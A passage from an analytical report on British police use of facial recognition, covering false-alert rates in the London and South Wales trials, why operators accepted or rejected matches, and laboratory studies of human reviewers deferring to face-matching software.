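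Big Brother Watch applies the press reports' approach to every deployment since 2016. It counts 150 false matches out of 175, or about 86%, though the group gives 84.7%. It argues that the true figure may be higher, because its observers saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and the police sometimes recorded these matches as true.

The measures gave very different results on the first day at Stratford. *Face Recognition* (2024), a technical paper that uses the force's data, reports that the cameras scanned about 10,000 people in six hours and the system raised five alerts. Officers stopped four people, all misidentified, and found nobody they were looking for. Even if all five alerts were false, that is one for every 2,000 faces, half the error rate the force quoted, so the day was unusually good by the force's measure.

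The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) also used the force's measure. It put false alerts in London and South Wales at no more than 1 in 1,000 faces scanned, and described the chance of being picked out by mistake as very low. That is true for a single passer-by, but the fact sheet did not show how likely an alert was to be right.

The Metropolitan Police published its own evaluation of all ten deployments in 2020, after working with the National Physical Laboratory. The evaluation covered each deployment's length, watchlist size and number of false alerts, as well as how many people officers spoke to and how many they arrested. It mainly assessed how well the software performed. At each deployment, the force used a test list of its own officers and technical staff, known as the blue list, to estimate how often the software missed people.

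When the force announced in January 2020 that it would start using live facial recognition in ordinary operations, it said that the system picked out 70% of the people on a watchlist whose faces the cameras captured, according to Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*. The Home Office had said "up to" 90% a few months earlier. The chance that police will catch a wanted person who walks by is lower than either figure, because officers may still reject the match or fail to find the person. In the six deployments, they failed to find 4 of the 26 people they went after. If they miss wanted people at the same rate, the 70% falls to about 59%, before allowing for correct matches that operators reject.

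In 2018 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, said that the force could have learned how often the system erred from a simulation with volunteers, without involving the public. The force ran a trial with only volunteers on the watchlist in April 2019, after the ten public deployments had ended. Its evaluators told the Essex researchers that the trial had taught them little about policing because conditions were too artificial. An operator who knows that nobody on the watchlist is wanted, and a team with nobody to arrest, will not behave as they would on a normal shift.

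The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who compared trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice, object that the British trials could not measure how many wanted people passed unnoticed (reported in Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*). The blue list partly addresses this objection, although staff who know where the cameras are may be easier to recognise than someone hurrying past with their head down.

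Yeung and Li's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the National Physical Laboratory's report contained no evidence for its claim that the trials indicated the technology would help police stop dangerous people and make London safer. To support that claim, the force would have needed to compare the arrests with what the same officers could have achieved by other means. The six deployments Fussey watched each took a full team of officers, and in total they produced eight arrests after alerts, one of them on a wrong match. Responding to Yeung and Li, the Metropolitan Police told Computer Weekly that its early operational testing, from 2016 to 2020, "was limited", and that it had therefore commissioned independent tests from the laboratory.

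## Why officers accepted or rejected live alerts

Officers in London tried to stop 26 of the 42 people whose alerts the Essex researchers analysed, and most of those they stopped were not on the watchlist. In a 2020 article, Fussey and colleagues combined fieldwork from both British trials to explain why officers believed so many wrong matches. The fieldwork covered 35 hours at seven deployments in South Wales and more than 50 hours at six in London. The two teams worked separately and compared results only after most of the fieldwork was over, which makes the similarities between their findings somewhat more convincing.

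### Seconds to decide

People keep walking after they set off an alert, so at an ordinary pace, operators have about seven seconds to compare the faces for every ten metres between the camera and the waiting officers. At Stratford, the officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so people were walking past them within seconds of an alert. As Fussey and Murray explain, officers this close have the best chance of catching someone, but the operators hardly have time to compare the faces. Moving the officers back gives the operators longer but makes it easier to lose the person.

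Late in the afternoon of the second day at Stratford, the system wrongly matched a woman with a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The officers were so close to the cameras that they had little time to decide, and she disappeared into the shopping centre before they could react.

Fussey and Murray think police should give operators more time, even if this makes people harder to catch, because most of the matches in London were wrong. This seems sensible if operators would use the extra seconds well, but the trials did not test whether they would.

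Equipment failures also delay officers. At 14:22 on 17 December 2018, in Leicester Square, the system raised an alert with a score of 0.57. The officer reviewing it decided almost at once to act and tried to radio the intervention team, but neither the radio nor the tablets worked. He leaned out of the van and tried the radio again, then ran after the person, who had by then crossed most of the square. An identity check showed the match was wrong. The researchers later looked at the two pictures again and noted that only the face on the watchlist had moles. A street camera might miss moles, but the eyes were also a different colour.

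The officer could have seen these differences from the van if he had taken longer, though he would probably have lost the person. Because the radio had failed, a colleague in the van who spotted the mistake would have had no easy way to call him back.

### Sending officers before deciding

London operators sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still comparing the faces, so that the intervention team could start looking before the person got away. Every time the operators did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the operators later decided that the match was wrong. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

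At the first Romford deployment, for example, officers began searching for the person in the fur-hooded coat while the operators were still discussing the match. The officers would have stopped the person before the operators rejected the match, but couldn't find them.

Part of the problem was that a radio message could mean either "keep this person in sight" or "stop this person", and Fussey and Murray recommend making clear which. One option raised early in the trials was to watch someone discreetly until the operators had decided. This would have let officers start early without committing them to a stop, although they would sometimes have followed people who were not on the watchlist.

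### When operators disagreed

In London, whenever the two operators in a van disagreed about whether to intervene, they ended up intervening, even though having two operators should allow one to correct the other. Disagreements in South Wales did not always lead to an intervention.

In the clearest London example, at 15:27 on 14 February 2019 in Romford, the system matched a woman with a score of 0.56. The operators could not agree, so they sent officers after her. The officers lost her in the crowd, and the operators then decided that she was not the person on the watchlist. If officers are sent whenever operators disagree, one convinced operator is enough to trigger a stop, so adding a second operator makes stops more likely, as the handheld devices did.

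The more cautious operator is not always right. At 13:00 on 18 December 2018, the day after the chase across Leicester Square, an alert in Soho scored 0.63, the highest score on either day there. The officers could not enlarge the picture on the system. One left the van quickly to find the person, while the others kept comparing the faces and were beginning to think the ages were too different. By then their colleague had made the stop, and an identity check confirmed that the person was wanted.

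This was the only match confirmed as correct that day. Fussey and Murray warn that running after everyone would have been a mistake. They are probably right, although nobody checked the identities of the other eight people.

The case also casts some doubt on how operators decided to reject matches. When the researchers logged a reason, it was always an obvious difference in sex, ethnicity or age, and in all three age cases the person on the watchlist looked older than the passer-by. Differences in sex and ethnicity are usually safe grounds for rejecting a match, but with age it depends on which face looks older. A passer-by who looks ten years older than the photograph may have aged since the police took it, but one who looks ten years younger is much less likely to be the same person.

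### Scores and briefings

South Wales operators learned in training that they should ignore the similarity score and compare the pictures. That advice was harder to follow because, according to Davies and colleagues, NEC's trainers also described the score as indicating the probability that both pictures showed the same person. Operators saw only the first score, though scores could rise as someone came closer to the camera.

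Operators paid attention to the similarity scores. They often read them aloud, especially high ones, and Fussey and colleagues describe several cases in London in which a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. These observations are better evidence that scores influenced operators than the South Wales statistics, which show that operators accepted more of the higher-scoring alerts at the later rugby matches. That pattern would appear even if operators never looked at the scores, because faces that score higher will usually look more alike to people too.

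Operators may have been right to use the score. At Soho and Romford, all six stops on matches that scored above 0.60 were correct, so a high score was useful evidence. But an operator who relies on the score no longer gives an independent second opinion, and is likely to accept a wrong match if its score is high.

Officers also heard strong claims about the technology before they started work. On 28 June 2018, an officer told the Stratford team that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". A briefing the following month described it as very accurate "despite misinformation". The same briefings told officers to make further checks and never to treat an alert as proof of identity.

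Even if the first claim had been true, alerts could still have been unreliable. A system that flagged every passer-by would spot everybody on the watchlist, but most of its alerts would be false. Officers accepted all five alerts at Stratford, where the researchers heard these claims, and such overconfidence was less common by the end of the trials. However, the system's operators held more balanced views than those expressed in the briefings, and five alerts are too few to show that the briefings made a difference.

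### Boredom and doubt

Operators were bored in both trials. At the Champions League final they had to deal with a stream of poor matches, while in London they often watched the screens for hours without an alert. When one came, the mood in the control room changed at once. Fussey and colleagues suggest that bored operators may lean towards accepting a rare alert because it gives them something to do.

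Fussey and Murray recommend measuring whether officers accept more matches after a long quiet spell, and their own log allows a rough attempt. At Soho and Romford, 7 alerts came at least an hour after the previous one that day, and officers acted on 6 of them. When the gap was shorter, they acted on 14 of 28. (This leaves out the first alert on each Soho day.)

Three of the six accepted alerts scored above 0.60 and were probably easier to believe, so boredom may not be the reason officers accepted them. Four of the six alerts led to the right person, and the other two people got away. But the alert on the second day at Stratford, when the operators had waited much longer, led to a wrong stop. There is a hint that officers accept more alerts after a quiet spell, but very little evidence that they judge them worse.

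False alerts could also make operators more sceptical. One South Wales operator grew visibly frustrated that his van was producing so few correct matches, and he began to trust the system less. On the same day, operators elsewhere in the city centre were finding and arresting wanted people. His doubts were reasonable given what he had seen, but they may have made him more likely than operators in other vans to reject a correct match.

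In London, too, rejections became more common after the first deployment, though by then the watchlist was more than four times as long and the setting was different. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2022) reports concerns and scepticism about live facial recognition beyond the vans, among 26 frontline British officers.

### "Assisted" facial recognition

Fussey and colleagues argue that the police were using "assisted" facial recognition (a term Davies and colleagues had already proposed in South Wales) rather than "automated" facial recognition. People choose who goes on the watchlist, where to point the cameras and how high to set the threshold, and they decide whether to act on each match. The results therefore depend on the police as well as the algorithm. Fussey and colleagues accept that "automated" may be the right word at a border gate.

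They also argue that the software influences the people who use it. An officer who recognises a wanted man in the street forms the suspicion personally. After an alert, the suspicion starts with the software, and the officer interprets it and passes it on. The authors think this primes officers to see the person as a suspect. Raising the threshold moves more of the decision to the software, because operators never see the matches it filters out.

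"Assisted" fairly describes who makes the final decision, but that person can still go along with almost anything the software suggests. The same article describes deference to the algorithm as "largely habitual", but stresses that some officers were sceptical. In a later chapter, Fussey (2025, *Facial recognition*) is warier of relying on human review. He writes that people rarely have the ability or motivation to examine complex AI systems objectively, and that what human review can do is "easily overstated".

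### Deference or a reasonable gamble

Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias. This may be correct, but officers could also have doubted a match and still decided that a stop was worth the risk.

Suppose S is the harm done by a needless stop, M is the harm done by letting a wanted person go, and p is the chance that a match is correct. Stopping the person has an expected harm of (1 − p) × S, and letting them go has an expected harm of p × M. Stopping them is therefore the better choice when p is greater than S ÷ (S + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the match has to be more likely right than wrong, which is the balance-of-probability standard the London operators were given. If missing a wanted person is four times as bad as a needless stop, any chance above 20% is enough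 to justify a stop.

At Soho and Romford, officers made 11 stops on matches that scored 0.60 or less, and only 2 were correct. Those stops were justified only if each correct one outweighed at least four and a half needless ones. Many people would accept that ratio for a suspect in a shooting, but fewer would for someone wanted over malicious messages. This may be why operators liked to know the offence, which helps them decide how much doubt to tolerate. In South Wales, alerts also showed a colour for the person's watchlist category, and operators worried when they could not find someone marked red, which meant the person might be dangerous.

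An officer who reasoned this way would have departed from the official standard without trusting the software too much. The London practice of intervening when opinions were split fits this explanation well, because it means choosing which mistake to risk. Sending officers out early also fits it well. The chase across Leicester Square could fit either explanation, because an officer with no time to study the faces might gamble on the match or believe it.

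Effort also affects whether officers accept an alert. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a general model in which a person can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. Someone who would be slightly more accurate than the system may still reasonably accept its answer if the improvement is not worth the work. For a facial recognition operator, though, rejecting a match can sometimes be the easiest choice. At the Champions League final, where nearly every match looked wrong, an operator could have saved effort by rejecting them all, and this would have looked like healthy scepticism in the records.

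Acceptance rates alone can't show whether officers defer to the software, because deference depends on what the officer would have thought without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the system's recommendation when it differs from their own. Under this framework, people rely too much if they follow the system in those cases more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

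Two operators can each accept 6 out of 10 alerts but rely on the software to different degrees. The first would have judged the same 6 pairs to be matches without the software and rejects the other 4, so her reliance is zero. The second would have picked only 2 of the pairs but accepts 4 more because the software suggested them. He disagreed with the software on 8 pairs and gave way on 4 of them, so his reliance is 50%. An observer in the van would record the same acceptance rate for both. If the software is better than the second operator at telling faces apart, he may not be relying on it too much.

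Stopping someone on an uncertain match is reasonable only if officers correctly judge the harm a stop does, and most of that harm falls on the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, was on his way home from volunteering in Croydon when the Metropolitan Police stopped him on a false alert. According to Computer Weekly, officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Officers who think of a stop as a quick question and an apology will accept matches they should reject, even if they don't trust the software too much.

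In 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee that police should monitor how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from the recommendations of such tools. This would show whether a force, or a particular operator, almost never rejects a match. To measure how much officers defer to the software, forces would also need to know whether officers thought the two faces matched before learning that the software had matched them. Forces can't find this out from a live alert, but an experimenter can show people the same pair of faces with and without the software's result.

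## Experiments on people checking facial recognition results

An officer who accepts a wrong match may be unable to tell the two faces apart, or may have doubts but defer to the software. Hiding the software's result won't help an officer who can't see that the faces differ. In a laboratory, researchers know which faces match and control what participants see, so they can measure poor face matching and deference separately. Most participants have been students, passport staff or people recruited online, and very few have been police officers.

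### Choosing from a candidate list

The Australian Passport Office uses facial recognition to look for people who apply for a passport under a second name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, based a test on this work. For each photograph from a real application, the office's software picked out the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

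In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants and 39% of children. The second compared 48 untrained people, 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job, and 7 facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud. Neither experiment included police officers. In the second experiment, everyone had up to 18 seconds per list. The untrained group got 47.6% right, the passport officers 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%.

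The passport officers scored slightly below 50%, which is what anyone would have scored by answering "not there" every time. Answering that way would also have caught no fraud. The officers had eight years' service on average and checked about 60 lists a day. Their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and those with longer service did no better.

The examiners overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else, but they were much less likely to choose a wrong one. When the applicant wasn't on the list, their error rate was 25 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Avoiding wrong choices is the more useful skill for police, since a wrong choice puts an innocent person under suspicion. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

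In older experiments, researchers put together ten-face line-ups, and people made errors on about 30% of them. The passport test was harder partly because people age, and the two photographs of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why students picked a stranger from about 55% of the lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the software, which searches an enormous database for the strangers who are easiest to mistake for the applicant.

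Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a suspect to fool a reviewer. A line-up of ten people would hardly ever include such a lookalike. A database of 16.5 million faces, roughly the size of the Police National Database, would contain about 165, and good software would put them at the top of the list. Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2015, so they find the right person more reliably when that person is in the database, but they probably also find closer lookalikes when the person isn't.

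One result from the passport test fits this explanation. Participants did slightly better with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%), although most earlier studies had found that people are worse at matching faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose lookalikes from. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

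*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the candidate list grew longer. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more wrong candidates to choose from.

### Specialists and super-recognisers

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared 184 people on pairs of faces chosen to be difficult. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". Students rated the pairs in one session, while everyone else had three months and could work as they would on a real case.

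The researchers scored each participant by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen matching pair of faces above a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Group | People tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who do faster and less rigorous comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
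| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Phillips and colleagues required those in their study to have passed a standard test or to work professionally as super-recognisers, for example at the Metropolitan Police. The three specialist groups scored too closely to rank reliably. Each had at least one member who scored below the median student, so a job title doesn't guarantee skill. The algorithms tested, which are now outdated, scored between 0.68 for a 2015 algorithm and 0.96 for a 2017 one.

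In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven super-recognisers, who are unusually good at recognising faces, got 76% of lists right on the passport candidate-list test, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance.

*Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) is one of the few studies with police participants. The officers took the same candidate-list test and another that involved comparing selfies with passport photographs, and they showed superior ability. But a force had already picked them for their talent, so we can't infer from their results how well an ordinary officer would do.

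Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. An investigator may find it harder to treat a match as only a lead when the reviewer sounds certain.

People also make errors when they can see the person in the flesh. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. A member of an intervention team who checks a person against a watchlist photograph has much the same task, usually with less time and a less cooperative subject.

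### What a "same person" label does

Researchers can measure deference by showing people pairs of faces along with a computer's supposed decision. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used labels that were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People were most accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

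Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 members of the public in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Each person judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the pairs. The others also saw a label beside each pair, either "same person" or "different people". Half of them were told that a computer had made these decisions, and half that a human had. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half the people who saw labels and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no useful information.

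Without a label, people wrongly accepted 19% of the pairs showing two different people as matches. The rate was 25% when the pairs were labeled "same person" and 17% when they were labeled "different people". Of the 25 errors per hundred pairs with a "same person" label, about 19 would have happened without the label because people are bad at matching faces, and about 6 came from deferring to it.

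The label also made people accept slightly more of the true matches (72%, compared with 66% when it read "different people"). They could tell matching pairs from strangers about as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same". Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not distract people from the faces. If so, telling operators to concentrate harder may do little to reduce deference.

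The label had the same effect whether participants were told it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. Apparent automation bias may partly be a tendency to go along with any earlier opinion. An investigating officer who knows that an analyst has already confirmed a match could be swayed in the same way, so the officer's second look is less of a safeguard than it seems.

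An algorithm's decision influences people more when the faces they are checking are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found a stronger effect when the faces were masked. Operators may likewise rely on an alert most when a hood or bad light makes the face hard to see.

### Overruling a better algorithm

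The labels in the two early experiments were wrong far more often than a good algorithm would be. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) simulated a more realistic system. They based its decisions on a real algorithm, gave it a few errors on the pairs that were hardest for that algorithm, and told participants its true accuracy.

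In the first experiment, 53 people recruited online in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. They got about 21 wrong alone and 14 wrong with help. The system on its own got 2 wrong, so at least 12 or so of the errors people made with help came from overruling a correct answer.

Participants also did worse on the pairs that the system got wrong. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the system make mistakes only on pairs that people working alone got right at least 89% of the time. Participants often accepted those mistakes too.

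Other studies found the same pattern with different faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 Americans online. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested another 129 and showed the faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. None of these studies recruited police.

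| Experiment | People helped by the system | Right when alone | Right with the system's help | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, decision only | 53 | 75% | 83% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, decision and score | 48 | 76% | 87% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65% | 79% | 92.3% |

The system's help made people more accurate in every experiment, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone. Carragher and colleagues found that people who said they trusted the system gained more from it than people who didn't. Three participants made no mistakes alone, then made one to three with the system's help. A few people got every answer right with its help, so it was possible to correct the system's errors.

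Hua and colleagues asked people for an answer, showed them the system's decision, and then let them change their answer. The published counts are therefore enough to estimate reliance as Guo and colleagues define it.

Overall, participants switched to the system's answer in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. When the system was right and they had been wrong, they switched about 49% of the time. When the system was wrong and they had been right, they switched between 31% and 45% of the time, depending on how long they had seen the faces. Participants who had said they were guessing were the most likely to switch.

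Participants in these experiments relied on the system too little, because on average they would have done better by accepting all its answers. But they also gave up many of their own correct answers when the system was wrong. Asking people to trust the system more, or less, can fix one of these problems only by worsening the other, unless people get better at noticing when the system is wrong.

### Random scores and criminal records

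Retrospective search software often shows other details alongside a face. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of these details on 149 American adults recruited online and presumably untrained in comparing faces. Each participant saw two simulated searches, each showing a surveillance image of a real suspect with three lookalikes, all presumably innocent. Participants could choose one of the lookalikes or none.

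In one search, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to three lookalikes. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the top score as more similar to the suspect (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest (3.2) scores. But the scores had no effect on whom they accused. The 110 people who accused someone split almost evenly among the three faces.

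In the other search, the random detail was biographical. One man supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions. About 22 people picked the man who had been in prison and so could not have committed the crime.

That last result suggests that many participants weren't reading carefully. Only 21 of the 149 passed the attention check by the standard the researchers had set beforehand, but the analysis included everyone. The men with scores were also all white and the men with biographies all Black, while most participants were white. The experiment therefore can't show that a criminal record influences people more than a score does, but it does show that irrelevant information can change whom people accuse. That is a reason to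 worry about reviewers who like to know the offence before they compare the faces.

In the search with scores, 74% of people picked an innocent man, but they spread their choices evenly among the candidates, so bias from the scores can't have been the main cause. As in the Maryland experiment, the larger problem was that people were too ready to see a match.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) modelled their experiment on the system used by Italian police, which returns 50 candidates for every search. Some of the researchers work for the Italian forensic police, but the 180 participants were students and other members of the public. Each participant studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it among 50 others. Participants could display the original face beside any candidate, so the task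 involved both memory and direct comparison.

Participants did best when they could see a whole group of faces at once. With this layout they picked a stranger from 28% of the lists that didn't contain the right person, compared with about 40% when they saw the faces one at a time or in a column of four. Similarity percentages made no significant difference overall.

### What might reduce errors

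The evidence is strongest for choosing reviewers by ability. People differ widely in how well they match faces, and White and colleagues cite evidence that these differences are fairly stable across tests. A force could test its officers on candidate lists and assign the work to those who do well. Years of service would be a poor basis for choosing reviewers, since they made no difference to accuracy among passport staff.

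The case for training is weaker. Examiners do better than other people, but White and colleagues could not tell whether this came from training, natural ability or years of working alongside other specialists. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent, and report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training.

Telling people whether their answers were right has improved their face matching in some experiments, but operators can get little of this feedback at work because their mistaken rejections are rarely discovered.

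Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the software's score and criminal records, and shuffling the candidates. The best support comes from fingerprint research. In one experiment they describe, researchers shuffled the results of computer searches before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

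Results with faces are mixed. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners either an algorithm's similarity score or only its decision. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score may therefore be less harmful than an alert alone, because it can show that a match was borderline.

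Showing people a percentage score and telling them to ignore it may be the worst option. Naser and colleagues found that, when faces were shown one at a time, participants who saw no scores picked a stranger from 24% of the lists that did not include the right person. Among participants who saw scores and were told to disregard them, the figure was 52%. Each group had only 20 people and the overall pattern was not statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating. The result is still a concern for forces that train operators to ignore scores they can see, as South Wales did.

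The Italian results also count against another suggestion from Stewart and Kukucka, that reviewers see candidates one at a time. They took the idea from research on eyewitnesses, who have to compare each face with a memory. Reviewers can look at the probe image as often as necessary, so a method that works for witnesses may not work for reviewers.

Combining independent opinions has produced the largest gains. When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately, three super-recognisers or four examiners together reached a median score of 1. Even ten students together reached only 0.88, which was below the typical score of a single examiner.

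Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's also gave a median of 1, which means that at least half of the examiners ranked every pair correctly with the algorithm's help. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) calls this "perfect accuracy", but the other examiners may have made errors. Someone would still have to decide how high a combined rating must be before police act on it.

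This is the opposite of what happened when people saw the system's answer first, probably because the human and the algorithm judged independently. If they make different mistakes, averaging their judgments cancels out some of those mistakes. Once the human has seen the algorithm's answer, the two start to make the same mistakes. Discussion can have a similar effect. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs who worked together generally did no better than the better partner would have done alone.

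Police can't easily copy the method. The algorithm has already given every face on a candidate list a high score, so adding that score again helps less than it did in the experiment. The operator of a live system also knows that an alert means the software has classified the two faces as the same person. For retrospective searches, a force could at least have two analysts judge the list without knowing each other's choices.

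Extra time helped a little in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. People working alone got about 63% right after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and 68% after 10 seconds. With the system's help, the figures were 78% and 80%. People also changed their answers to agree with the system more often when they had less time. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

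This suggests that moving officers further from the cameras would give operators a small advantage, and it might help specialists more. White and colleagues note that examiners' superiority is clearest when they have longer to look, so a force with only a few examiners would probably gain more by assigning them to retrospective searches than to a live facial recognition van.

### From volunteers to police officers

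Ordinary police officers may be better at these tasks than students, but the passport officers weren't, despite years of practice. Experience is also unlikely to protect officers from bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

The error rates from these experiments don't apply directly to police searches. In most of the experiments, half the pairs or lists contained a true match. If most of the people police search for are not in the database, a much larger share of the names that reviewers pick will be wrong. Suppose only 10 of 100 searches return the right person, and the reviewer performs as the students did on the passport test. The reviewer would pick the right person 4 or 5 times and would pick an innocent person from about 50 of the other 90 lists. A careful analyst who expected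 few matches would presumably pick someone less often, but would still need to be far more accurate than the students for most of the names to be right.

The share of false matches in live use has been both higher and lower than in the experiments. In the London trials of 2018–2019, most of the people officers stopped were not on the watchlist, so an operator who trusted every alert would have been wrong more often than right. In POST's figures for 2024–25, about one alert in 200 was false, so trusting the system is now almost always right and the operator's main task is to catch the rare error. That task may be harder, because White and colleagues cite evidence that people checking photo ID miss more impostors when impostors are rare. Mismatches in that research made up one pair in ten, a much higher rate than among the 2024–25 alerts.

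Volunteers did not have to search a crowd or answer a radio, and no colleague was already chasing the suspect. They faced no consequences for accusing an innocent person or letting a dangerous one go. Most compared several fairly good photographs a minute, while a police analyst may have a blurred image and hours to study it. These differences could make police either more or less accurate than volunteers.

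Forces could find out how often reviewers make mistakes by testing them during their normal work. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to real candidate lists to see how often staff miss them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. If an analyst picks one of them, the force learns about the mistake without arresting anyone.

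## Reviewing ranked lists of suspects in South Wales

In July 2017, a few weeks after the Champions League final, South Wales Police began offering retrospective searches to its officers. Staff who already organised identity parades took on the work in addition to their existing duties. Davies and colleagues evaluated this unit and the camera vans until March 2018. One researcher visited the unit three times, for eight hours in total, so their account depends partly on operators' descriptions of their own work.

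An NEC engineer trained the staff for about two hours, mainly on the software's features. Theft accounted for 71% of the 2,136 requests that followed. The others included 80 for assaults, 37 for sexual offences, 31 for robberies and one for a murder.

### From request to result

An officer sent a picture to the unit, where one person dealt with each day's requests. That person copied the picture to the only laptop that ran the software. If the software found a face in the picture, it searched about 450,000 custody photographs and returned a list of up to 200 candidates.

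Operators then viewed possible matches side by side with the probe image. They compared much the same features as their colleagues in the vans, along with ears, facial hair, scars and tattoos. Sometimes they also drew on their knowledge of people they had come across before. If they were still unsure, they noted the case numbers of the most likely candidates, went back to their own computers and looked them up in police records, checking details such as location and previous offences. Finally, they told the investigating officer whether they had found a match, which the force treated as intelligence.

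Operators said in October 2017 that a request typically took about an hour from start to finish. That could be true of the three or so requests a day that had a picture the software could search, but not of every request, because the unit was completing about ten each weekday with one person on the job. Even if the operator spent the whole hour comparing faces, they would have only 18 seconds for each face on a full list.

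### Looking up the candidates

Checking records is sensible detective work. If two men look equally like a burglar filmed in Cardiff, the one who lives nearby and has burgled houses before is the better suspect. But once the operator uses this information to choose him, the result is no longer a judgement about faces alone. An investigator who doesn't realise this may count the man's address and record against him a second time. Stewart and Kukucka warn that decisions based on irrelevant background details can lead to this kind of double-counting.

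Suppose the faces alone suggest a 20% chance that a candidate is the burglar, or odds of 1 to 4. His address and record are four times as likely to be found for the real burglar as for an innocent lookalike. That raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, and the operator reports a possible match. If the investigator thinks the 50% came from the faces alone and then takes the address and record into account, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, without any new evidence.

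A criminal record is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because everyone in the database has a custody photograph. If 30% of them had been arrested for theft, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of ten innocent lookalikes had a theft arrest. An operator who looks up enough candidates will usually find one whose record fits the crime.

Davies and colleagues raise a related concern about "bureaucratic suspicion", the sociologist David Matza's term for the police habit of rounding up the usual suspects instead of working from the crime towards a culprit. A search of custody photographs can only return people the police already know. If the operator then uses records to choose among them, people with a history of similar offences are at a further disadvantage.

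Police could still benefit from the records if they compared the faces first. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that reviewers record a decision before they see information that may be relevant but could bias them, and document any later change. This would have been easy in South Wales, where the records were on a different computer from the faces. The force has instead made the records check part of its standard process. South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Policy Document for the use of Retrospective Facial Recognition Technology (RFR)* defines a possible match as one that leads the operator to search police records further, and tells operators to consider local intelligence when they decide whether it is a match.

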